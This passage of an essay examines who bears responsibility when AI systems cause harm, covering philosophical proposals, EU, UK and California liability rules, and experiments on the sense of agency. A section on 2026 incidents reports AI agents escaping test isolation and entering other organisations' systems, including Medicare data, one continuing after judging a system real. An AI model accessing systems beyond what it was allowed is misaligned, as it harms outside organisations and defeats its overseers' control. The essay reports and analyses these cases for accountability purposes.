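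Kiener argues that such a power exists by comparing it with promising. The philosopher David Owens argues that promises bind us because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. If a friend promises to help you move house, you can insist on it or let him off. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest in being owed an explanation, because being owed one gives them a say in what happens next, which they don't get if the company explains itself as a favour.

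Anyone free to take responsibility is also free to decline it. Kiener replies that taking responsibility can be generous, and even obligatory when the harm is severe and nobody else could take it meaningfully. He would also allow institutions to make answerability a condition of some positions. He accepts that this would narrow the gap but might not close it.

### Sharing responsibility in a hospital

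A radiologist studies an X-ray and suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because her treatment was delayed. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) argue that nobody is to blame for part of what went wrong, and that the people who build and use such systems should volunteer to share responsibility for it.

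Developers would accept a duty to anticipate errors and correct the system after one occurs. The hospital and its staff would accept a duty to explain the system's recommendations and answer for the harm. In practice, the radiologist would tell the patient that he had relied on a system that rarely makes mistakes, that this had caused her grave harm, and that he was sorry to have failed her. The hospital might help cover her family's losses even if it did not regard the error as malpractice. The developer would use the error to improve the system.

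Lang and colleagues think all of them should accept these duties because they knowingly chose a system that nobody could fully understand. They say that refusing would be wrong but not blameworthy. To explain how this is possible, they borrow the idea of "forced supererogation" from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Usually, people who decline to do something heroic can do something merely acceptable instead. In Cohen's cases there is no acceptable alternative, so a person must either do more than duty requires or do wrong.

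It is doubtful that the hospital's staff are in that position. Lang and colleagues say that people who choose an opaque system are culpably ignorant of how it works, and that people who rely on human judgement instead are culpably ignorant of what the system would have found. If the staff's ignorance is culpable, they are not blameless. But if the hospital was right to choose the more accurate system, it is hard to see what was culpable about the choice.

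Lang and colleagues limit their proposal to healthcare. They think it might also work in other organisations with a clear structure, such as armies, but might be less plausible for self-driving cars. A bank has a clear enough structure, so the vendor of its credit model could agree to monitor the model for bias and repair it, and the bank could agree to answer to refused applicants and compensate them.

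### An oversight body

Sienknecht, in *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, considers governments that use AI to help decide whether to go to war. The machine is not a moral agent, and no individual can be held responsible for the decision because so many people contribute to the machine's output. Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor that cannot bear responsibility itself. An AI oversight body within the decision-making process would make it possible to assign this responsibility to particular people. Sienknecht argues that the more autonomous the machine is, the denser the network of proxy relationships must be.

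The term can be confusing because *Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) is about people who act through others, such as a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent. Sienknecht's proposal is for machines that, unlike the agent, cannot answer for what they do.

Members of an oversight body would accept their role before any harm occurred, so they would have time to examine the system. After a disastrous decision, they should at least have to explain publicly why they let the machine influence it. For this to be fair, they would also need the power to delay or reject its advice. Otherwise the body would be another moral crumple zone, blamed for decisions it could not control.

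### Whether accepting responsibility works

Accepting responsibility after the harm can still make sense, even though it is too late to take more care, because the person can still explain, apologise and follow up. A more difficult objection is that the person may already have a duty to do these things. If a victim badly needs an explanation and an engineer can easily give one, perhaps the engineer must give it whether or not she has accepted responsibility.

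Kiener replies that such duties are usually too general for a victim to claim anything from a particular person. They also cannot include a duty to apologise, because an apology from someone who is not responsible only expresses regret.

An ordinary promise would achieve most of the same things, though. The engineer could promise to find out what went wrong and report back within a month, and the victim could hold her to it. But the promise would not make her responsible for the harm, which on Kiener's view she must be before she can apologise. The comparison with promising does not show that she can become responsible by saying so, because a promise creates a duty to do something in future but does not change her connection to what has already happened.

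Employers can also press people into accepting responsibility. Suppose that after the auditor's report the bank's managers tell the officer to take responsibility publicly or lose her job. A promise made under threat does not bind, so if taking responsibility works like promising, hers would not bind either. This argument is harder to apply to a clause in her contract that makes her responsible, since most people accept jobs because they need the money and their contracts still bind them. The clause would be unfair if it made her answerable for matters she could neither understand nor influence.

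Lang and colleagues consider a similar objection, that the radiologist ought to defer to the better system and then suffers for doing so. They reply that sharing responsibility reduces each person's burden, and that everyone involved knew the system would sometimes be wrong. But the burdens are unequal, since the radiologist has to tell a patient that he failed her, while the developer has to retrain its model.

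She might treat his apology as an admission of wrongdoing and sue him. Lang and colleagues answer that doctors should face fewer claims overall if the technology reduces errors. They cite a Google system for reading mammograms, which they say reduced missed cancers by 9.4% relative to US radiologists. Fewer claims overall may reassure the hospital, but they do not help a doctor whose apology has led to a lawsuit. The hospital could protect him by agreeing to pay his legal costs and any damages.

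Whether accepting responsibility satisfies victims depends partly on what they want. In 2012 a New York hospital discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis shortly afterwards. The hospital then required staff to complete extra checklists before discharging patients. Lang and colleagues argue that the hospital owed this change to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. A family that mainly wants to prevent similar deaths may value such a change more than punishment.

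Victims may still not get the explanation they want. Lang and colleagues argue that opacity creates responsibility gaps because people can have a duty only to do what is possible. By the same principle, if the radiologist cannot explain why the system wrongly classified the tumour as benign, volunteering to take responsibility cannot give him a duty to explain it. He can still tell the patient why he trusted the system.

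Accepting responsibility in advance does least for victims who want someone punished. Kiener acknowledges that his proposal can close a gap in answerability without closing the gap in liability to blame and punishment. Victims who learn that the apologetic engineer did nothing wrong may suspect the company of using her to protect someone else.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Legislators can use strict liability to make someone pay for harm even if no one has volunteered to take responsibility. Goetze thinks this may be good policy, but that it leaves open the moral question of how to judge the person who pays. For someone with medical bills, the money may matter more than that question.

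The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces one from 1985. Both make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The new Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety.

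Injured people often lack the evidence to prove a defect. Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

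Even with the documents, a claimant may not be able to show how a complex system went wrong. Article 10 then requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link between the defect and the harm, or both, if two conditions are met:

- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

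Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose, and experts cannot find the error in its neural network. The court would still presume a defect if she showed, without identifying the error, that the pump was probably defective, perhaps by ruling out other causes. The manufacturer could then try to rebut that presumption. A court must also presume a defect if a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Those requirements might eventually include the AI Act's Article 14 on human oversight.

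The Directive is less strict than it sounds, because manufacturers are liable only if the product was defective. A diagnostic system that is much more accurate than doctors might not be defective just because it misses a tumour. Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. This defence could protect makers of the kind of learning machine that worried Matthias.

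Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and it will cover only products that go on the market after that date. At the end of 2025, most had not yet passed the necessary legislation, and Germany's cabinet had only just approved a bill. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so if a country misses the deadline, people there may have to rely on the old rules until it passes its law.

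The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to accompany the new product rules. The directive would have helped people who had to prove that someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

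### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a self-driving car goes on the road. To qualify as self-driving, a car must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. Each authorised car must have a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", that is responsible for making sure the car keeps meeting this standard. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds information it must provide.

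The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. She is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding. She remains responsible for other things, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts. The car may signal her to take over, and she loses her immunity if she has not done so by the end of the time allowed.

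A 2018 law, which the Act amends, deals separately with compensation. When an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore do not have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed before they are paid.

This is much fairer to the weaker party than asking her to accept responsibility voluntarily. She is not blamed for driving she was not supposed to control, and the duty falls on a company that can change the software. But it would not protect a driver like the one in *Benavides v. Tesla*, because Autopilot requires constant supervision and so would not qualify as self-driving.

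Most of this scheme is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the British government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. It also planned to allow pilot schemes for driverless taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026, under a separate system of permits.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is much narrower. It applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. These defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still use other defences, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault.

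AB 316 would rule out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, but not Matthias's argument, which does not treat the machine as responsible.

### The loan case under two rules

Suppose the refused applicants sue for the extra interest they paid after borrowing elsewhere. Under a fault rule, the court would ask whether the bank or the vendor had failed to take reasonable care. In the original case, the bank had failed to do so, and so had the vendor if it sold the model without testing it properly.

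In the altered case, the bank could argue that nobody would have foreseen that the model would rely on the time of day people applied. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that when AI agents cause personal injuries in the United States, developers should not be able to use this kind of defence merely because the harm came about in a new or obscure way.

If courts extended that reasoning to lending, the bank could not use its surprise about the time of day as a defense. But the applicants would still need to identify something the bank or the vendor should have done differently. If running the model was a reasonable risk and there was no practical way to detect the bias, the applicants would lose the case and bear the harm themselves.

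Under a strict liability rule, they would be compensated in both cases. Legislators would have to decide whether the bank or the vendor should pay. The bank is easier for an applicant to find, while the vendor is usually better able to repair the model. The law could make the bank pay first and let it claim some of the money back from the vendor, as British law does with car insurers. The officer would owe nothing, which seems right if she was careful.

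Existing laws would provide only part of this protection. The EU Product Liability Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used professionally. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability. So the applicants could not use it to recover their extra interest, however defective the model was. The Automated Vehicles Act covers only vehicles. AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new right to sue.

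The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have helped the applicants more, because it was not limited to physical harm, but they would still have had to prove fault. Their best existing option in the EU is probably anti-discrimination law. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers services available to the public and forbids apparently neutral practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the provider can justify them. Applicants do not have to prove that the bank meant to discriminate, so they might succeed even in the altered case. They would find it easier to sue the bank than the vendor, because the vendor offered them no service.

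### The economic argument

The main economic objection to strict liability is that it can discourage useful activities. Suppose that, discrimination aside, a credit model's ordinary mistakes cost wrongly refused applicants €500,000 a year. The model earns the bank €300,000 a year and is worth another €400,000 to borrowers whom the bank's older methods would have turned away, so its benefits exceed its harm by €200,000. But if the bank had to pay for every mistake, it would lose €200,000 a year and would probably stop using the model.

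One reply is that the bank could charge the new borrowers a little more. If that brought in more than €200,000, keeping the model would be worthwhile. If the bank could not do this, the government could subsidise the model, which would be fairer than letting everyone else benefit while the people it wrongly refused bear the loss.

Under a fault rule, the bank pays nothing for the mistakes that remain once it has taken reasonable care. Suppose an extra check would cost €50,000 and prevent €150,000 of harm. A court could treat the bank as negligent for omitting it only if someone could show that the check existed and would have worked. With an opaque model, the bank and the vendor may be the only ones able to find that out, and a fault rule gives them little financial reason to try. Under strict liability, the bank would have to pay for the harm, so running the check would save it €100,000.

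This reply is strongest when errors occur at a predictable rate. A bank that knows that roughly 3% of its refusals are mistakes can budget for them or buy insurance. Insurers would find it much harder to price a kind of harm that nobody had anticipated, and a small vendor might go bankrupt before compensating the people it harmed.

Kiener's objections to strict liability for commanders are weaker here, because the bank profits from the model and an order to pay compensation does not carry the stigma of a conviction for war crimes. Liability might also make the bank's managers more attentive, since harm to outsiders can indirectly lead to claims against a company's directors and officers (Petrin 2026, *Corporate Accountability for AI*).

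Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* discusses a different approach, modelled partly on New Zealand's no-fault compensation for accidents. It would pay victims promptly, without first establishing who was to blame, and spread the cost widely. That would help people whom a bankrupt vendor could not pay. But if careful and careless companies contributed the same amount, neither would save money by preventing errors, so the scheme would need to charge companies with worse records more.

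## Whether opacity and unpredictability excuse anyone

Blame depends on what people knew, though a no-fault scheme could compensate a refused applicant regardless. Those who build or use AI systems often plead opacity, meaning they could not understand an output, or unpredictability, meaning they could not foresee it. Operators are more likely to plead opacity, because they have the output in front of them when they act. Developers and deployers are more likely to plead unpredictability, because they make their decisions long before the output exists.

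### How much the operator has to understand

*It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* gives the example of a doctor who receives a cancer diagnosis from an AI system and does not know how the system reached it.

The doctor does not know the calculations that turned a scan into a diagnosis, but that excuses nobody. A pharmacist who hands over ten times the right dose cannot plead that she never learned how the drug acts on cells. The doctor may also not know the system's reasons, meaning which features of the scan counted for or against cancer. Or she may know only how often such diagnoses are wrong. The disagreement is over whether she needs to know the reasons or whether the error rate is enough.

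In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that operators often need to know the reasons behind a system's recommendations. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April, a Black woman, because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert doesn't know this and has good grounds for trusting the system because a watchdog has accredited it.

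Their argument relies on the knowledge condition. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes her neighbour knows that she is turning on a light but cannot know that she is electrocuting anyone, so she is not to blame for the electrocution. Similarly, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but cannot know that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could change this. If it listed April's college, hobbies and postcode as the decisive factors, Herbert might recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and check how the system had rated similar candidates.

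Baum and colleagues add a case in which Herbert and the system disagree. Herbert has put April among his top three candidates, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her mix of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice will be arbitrary whether he follows the system or overrules it. Baum and colleagues conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it matches what Herbert would have done anyway, and that when it doesn't, it deprives him of the responsibility he was there to bear.

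If the system is independent and reliable, its agreement gives Herbert more reason to be confident in his choice. If it disagrees with him and its past choices have done much better than his own, he has a good reason to defer to it, even without knowing why it left April out. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record helps, but they point out that the two records may be equally good, and that it can be hard to establish a record at all. The second problem is serious in hiring and lending, because a company rarely learns how the people it turned away would have done.

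Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that if machines cannot be held responsible for their outputs, this affects when those outputs can serve as reasons for belief. But a thermometer cannot be held responsible for its readings either, and people reasonably believe it because someone has checked it against other thermometers. An unexplained recommendation can also be evidence if someone has checked the system that produced it.

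How much an operator has to know depends on what others blame her for. Suppose the loan officer knows only that one in ten of the model's refusals turns away someone who would have repaid. If she could easily review these refusals and never does, she may deserve blame for carelessness. She would need to know more to deserve blame for discrimination, but not necessarily the model's reasons. A table of the model's error rates by ethnic group would be enough to warn her. Baum and colleagues can accept this, because they claim only that explanations are one good way to make someone responsible, and in some settings perhaps the best or only one.

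An explanation also takes away an excuse, because an officer who was shown the model's reasons can no longer say she had no way of knowing that the refusal she signed was discriminatory. That is fair only if she had time to read the reasons, the authority to act on them, and the background to know that models can discriminate. Without that background, she would see nothing wrong with a postcode among the reasons. Baum and colleagues suggest that if Herbert lacked this knowledge, the fault might belong to whoever should have made sure he had it.

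### Explanations that are plausible but untrue

Baum and colleagues want the system to give reason explanations, which would tell Herbert what role each fact played in a recommendation and how much weight it had. In another version of the case, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system might report that it would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. Herbert would still not know whether the bribe counted against her or only cancelled the value of her degree, and he might agree with one of these judgements and not the other.

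The facts cited in an explanation must have actually contributed to the recommendation. Baum and colleagues rule out confabulations, but a neural network may contain no reasons in a form anyone could read, so they accept approximations. One method, LIME, builds a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs as the original for cases close to the one in question, then explains the simpler model. Baum and colleagues point out that the reasons people give for their own actions are often simplifications too.

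However, two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose that, among applicants with similar files, nearly everyone who has moved house recently lives in the same few neighbourhoods, where most people belong to one ethnic group. The network marks down applicants from those neighbourhoods, but the simpler model fits its outputs just as well by marking down those who moved recently. The officer reads that the applicant has moved twice in two years, considers this a sensible reason for caution, and signs.

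She would have been better off with no explanation, because she might then have stayed suspicious. But she also has a better excuse than before, because she looked for the reasons and received false ones. The fault lies with whoever supplied the explanation without testing it. An easy test is to change the number of moves in a copy of the file, leave the neighbourhood alone, and run the network again. If it still recommends refusal just as strongly, the explanation was wrong.

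Opacity is a poor excuse for people who chose it without good reason. Lang and colleagues borrow the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act" for a blameworthy act that leaves a person less able to know what she needs to know. A bank seems to commit such an act if it chooses a neural network when it could have bought a scorecard that anyone can read and that is almost as accurate. The bank has a better excuse if the network is far more accurate.

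### People who cannot explain themselves

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think philosophers have made too much of opacity, because people are opaque as well. In some experiments, seeing a national flag without consciously noticing it moved participants' votes towards centrist parties. Hunger, tiredness and stereotypes also seem to influence people's decisions without their knowledge. When asked for our reasons, we may sincerely give ones that had little to do with what we did. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate, but the general point does not depend on any one experiment.

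They imagine a clinician who misses a diagnosis and honestly cannot say why. She looked at the symptoms and laboratory results and judged that they indicated a different disease. Nobody would conclude that no one is responsible. She and her patient both know that she has to answer for the mistake.

Vallor and Vierkant explain this with a theory that responsibility is more like skill at mountain biking than a fixed trait, because people lose it if they do not keep it up. We hold each other responsible partly to maintain that skill. The patient's distress may make the clinician more careful, or more willing to ask a colleague, even if she never finds out what went wrong in her reasoning.

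This works because the clinician is vulnerable to the patient. Unlike a machine, she can feel shame and can lose her reputation or her job. Vallor and Vierkant argue that the people around a machine often aren't vulnerable in this way either. In their second case, a patient uploads test results and an automated system gives her a wrong diagnosis that leaves her permanently disabled. A medical professional only checks samples of the system's work, as one member of a team that also includes engineers and data scientists. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them should answer to her. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap.

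They change the case to show that opacity isn't the cause. In the new version, a single medic invented and built the system and is its only user. He understands the wrong diagnosis no better than the team did, but he is plainly the one who must answer for it.

The comparison shows that opacity does not excuse anyone from answering for a decision. But Vallor and Vierkant accept that the clinician's error may be blameless, so their argument, like Kiener's, does not rule out cases where no one is to blame.

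There is also a difference that counts against the people who use machines. Nobody can show a clinician the same 10,000 patients twice, changing only their ethnicity, to find out whether it affects her judgement. A bank can do roughly that with a credit model in an afternoon. Its managers may never learn the model's reasons, but they can learn a great deal about its habits, so they have less of an excuse for not knowing about a bias than an employer has for not noticing one in an employee. (They may lack the data, though. Baum and colleagues point out that developers often have no record of characteristics such as sexual orientation, and that good overall figures can hide a bias.)

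Vulnerability alone does not make someone suitable to hold responsible. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent who faces stranded passengers but can do almost nothing except direct them to an app. She is exposed to their anger, but it cannot improve anything, because she did not cause the problem and cannot solve it. The loan officer whose overrides another department reverses is in the same position.

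Vallor and Vierkant diagnose the problem but leave the solution to future work. Their example of the inventor suggests part of a solution, which is to give a named person both the power to change the system and the duty to meet the people it harms.

### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The obvious reply to people who plead unpredictability is that they chose to use a system they knew was unpredictable, an argument Vallor and Vierkant attribute to the philosophers Himmelreich and Johnson. Baum and colleagues set a higher standard, holding that people who build or deploy a system are responsible for a particular output, even indirectly, only if someone could have foreseen it.

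Suppose the bank's model decides 10,000 applications a year and refuses 2,000 of them. To find out how often those refusals are wrong, the bank once lent to a random sample of the people the model would have refused, and a tenth of them repaid in full. The bank therefore knows that about 200 refusals a year, or 2% of all the model's decisions, turn away someone who would have repaid.

The bank should predict, for each applicant, that it will not wrongly refuse her, and it will be right 98% of the time. But it should also predict about 200 wrongful refusals over the year. If the errors are independent, the total will nearly always be between 160 and 240, and the chance of a year without any is roughly one in 10<sup>88</sup>. So the bank can be practically certain that wrongful refusals will happen, even though it cannot foresee any particular one.

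The standard set by Baum and colleagues would excuse the bank for all 200 errors, which cannot be right if it could easily have prevented some of them. Suppose an officer could review every refusal, at 20 minutes a file. That would take her about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work, and she would catch half the errors. If the bank skips the review to save her salary, it wrongs about 100 people. It is to blame for that decision, which it made in January knowing the numbers, even if it knew nothing about the applicants who would arrive in June.

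The bank was clearly at fault for omitting the review, which would have saved 100 of the 200. But nobody can say which 100, so each of the 200 can claim only an even chance that the omission made a difference to her.

If the bank does carry out the review, about 100 wrongful refusals remain. Like the false alarms of Matthias's cancer system, these are not the bank's fault if it has no reasonable way to avoid them. Baum and colleagues accept that the makers of the best possible system may have done nothing wrong, and they would put a person in charge of each decision so that someone could be responsible for the remaining errors. But an officer who reads a true explanation, thinks about it properly and still makes the wrong decision is not to blame either. Adding her may reduce the number of errors, which is a good reason to do it, but it doesn't guarantee that someone will be to blame for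 the rest.

The 2% figure can also hide discrimination, which is a different kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 150 of the 200 wrongful refusals are theirs. The model then wrongly refuses 15% of the minority applicants and about 0.6% of everyone else. A bank that knew only the overall rate could foresee that the model would wrongly refuse some applicants, but it could not foresee the discrimination from that rate alone.

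So it matters how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Almost anyone can foresee that something might go wrong, and if that were enough, unpredictability would never excuse anybody. A reasonable test is whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution, which "something might go wrong" is not. "The model will sometimes refuse good applicants" suggests a second look at refusals, and "the model may discriminate" suggests comparing outcomes across ethnic groups.

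Taking the precaution can then restore the excuse. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. Everyone knows that wheels occasionally come off, which is one reason to have cars checked, but a driver who has had her car checked may still drive it.

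### Who answered for the intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at two laboratories entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI made the first public disclosure on 21 July, announcing that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during security tests, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes.

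The tests were supposed to take place in a simulation, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular, the outside company running the tests with it, had known about the error. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The case resembles that of the bank and its vendor, each of which may have assumed that the other had tested the credit model.

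Anthropic could have blamed Irregular, but it said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", according to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. With the careful words "as if", Anthropic accepted the duty to prevent a repetition without saying how much of the fault was its own. Xinhua's paraphrase, that the company takes full responsibility, goes further.

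Before 21 July, Anthropic could truthfully say that no laboratory had publicly reported such an incident. But it was testing how well its models could break into computers, so it could foresee that a model might attack a real one if the isolation failed. Checking the isolation was an obvious precaution. The earliest incident dated from April, and the evidence was in the company's own records. Hamit reports that Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July after finding suspicious transcripts, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Since the search succeeded so quickly, an earlier one would probably have succeeded too.

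Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning that the models had not pursued aims of their own. The open connection explains how the models reached real systems, but it is a weaker explanation of the most serious case, in which the model continued after recognising that the system was probably real. In another case, the model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic might reasonably have been surprised by this difference in April, but not after July.

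In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). A late discovery does not show that Anthropic had ignored July's warning, because when a company finds an intrusion is little evidence of what it could have foreseen when the intrusion took place.

OpenAI's case in Australia involves two separate failures, an intrusion by its agent and a delay in reporting it. In June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address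 meant for tips from the public. Officials were also slow, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the email for nine days.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that the company should have handled its response better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he called the breach accidental.

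Unpredictability could excuse only the intrusion, which was harder to foresee than Anthropic's because the agent's task was research, not breaking into anything. But Information Age reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and nobody noticed what it had done for almost two months. OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models in real time during tests. This shows that monitoring was feasible a few months later, but does not prove that OpenAI was negligent in not doing it in June.

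Unpredictability does not explain the four-week delay in telling the government, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. Kwon did not claim otherwise. He said staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and had looked for technical contacts, and he admitted this was not good enough (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He also told the inquiry that, the week before the hearing, OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. OpenAI handled that intrusion much better but had less excuse for letting it happen, since by then it had known for more than two months that its agents could do such things.

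Kwon was a suitable person to face the inquiry, by the standard that Vallor and Vierkant's airline example suggests. Unlike the airline's desk worker, he helped lead an organisation that could change what had gone wrong. But he had come voluntarily, and Australia had little legal power over the company. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no existing law and that the police had opened no investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that reporting such breaches was voluntary, and said they would welcome a law requiring it (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

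In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one to consider a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. According to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's report, a developer could be guilty of this offence if its model did something harmful and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. The comparison with a gun is apt, because a person who fires a gun without checking whether it is loaded is at fault for not checking, even if they believed it was empty.

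To prove an offence of this kind, prosecutors would have to show what a company could reasonably have done before an intrusion, which would depend on the date. They would not have to show that the company had foreseen that particular intrusion. The public cannot yet judge OpenAI's case very well, because the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes.

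## Whether people feel less in control when a machine shares the task

An inquiry can establish what the loan officer knew and could have done, but not how much control she felt when she signed a refusal. This feeling, called the sense of agency, may affect whether she checks the next file or treats the result as someone else's responsibility. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) raises a similar concern that drivers who no longer feel in control of a partly automated car may behave as if they weren't needed.

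In most experiments, people report less control when a machine does more of the work or could act in their place. Psychologists also use an indirect measure called temporal binding, but its results often differ from what people report, and psychologists disagree about what it measures.

### Ratings and temporal binding

The simplest way to find out how much control people feel is to ask them to rate it, say from 1 to 100. But people can adjust their ratings. Wen and colleagues point out that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if they felt equally in control throughout.

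Temporal binding relies on a judgement of time instead. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they are. Early experiments found that this effect disappeared when the movement was involuntary, so researchers took the binding as a sign that people felt they had caused the tone.

In the original method, a participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of trials, she presses a key whenever she likes, with no tone following, and reports where the hand was when she pressed. In another, she hears a tone she did not cause and reports when it came. These two blocks measure how accurately she times each event by itself. She then does two blocks in which her keypress causes a tone a quarter of a second later. She reports when she pressed the key in one block and when she heard the tone in the other.

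Suppose she judges the time of both events correctly when they occur separately. When her press causes the tone, she judges the press to be 15 milliseconds too late and the tone 45 milliseconds too early. The interval lasts 250 milliseconds but seems to last 190, so the binding is 60 milliseconds.

Many researchers now ask participants to estimate the interval between the press and the tone, or to hold down a key for as long as it seemed to last. A shorter estimate means stronger binding. This method is quicker, but it cannot show whether the press or the tone seemed to shift in time. The judgements are noisy with either method, so researchers have to average many trials and cannot tell how much control someone felt on a particular occasion.

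### An aircraft at four levels of automation

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a task that resembled real work with a machine. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, watched a simulated plane follow its route. Whenever another aircraft got in the way, either the participant or the autopilot had to choose a new heading, enter it and engage it.

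A message then appeared after 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds to report whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the participant estimated the delay. After nine trials at one level of automation, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvres. The autopilot always detected the other aircraft, but the levels differed in who did the rest:

| Chose the heading | Entered it | Engaged it | Perceived delay | Rating of own causal role |
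|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | Participant | Shortest | Highest |
| Autopilot | Participant | Participant | Second shortest | Second highest |
| Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant | Second longest | Second lowest |
| Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot | Longest | Lowest |

The ratings are unsurprising, because participants who did less said they had done less. The time estimates are more interesting because participants at three of the four levels pressed the same button and waited for the same kind of message, so something before the press must have changed how long the wait seemed. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and preparing an action contribute to the sense of controlling its effects.

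The experiment was small. Each person gave only three estimates for each delay at each level of automation, and the level made no significant difference at the shortest delay. Berberian and colleagues report that each participant's time estimates correlated closely with their ratings (−0.84 on average), and they take this as evidence that binding measures agency. But each correlation came from only four points, and both measures changed steadily with automation. Anything else that did so, such as boredom, would also have correlated with the ratings.

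### Prediction, choice and attention

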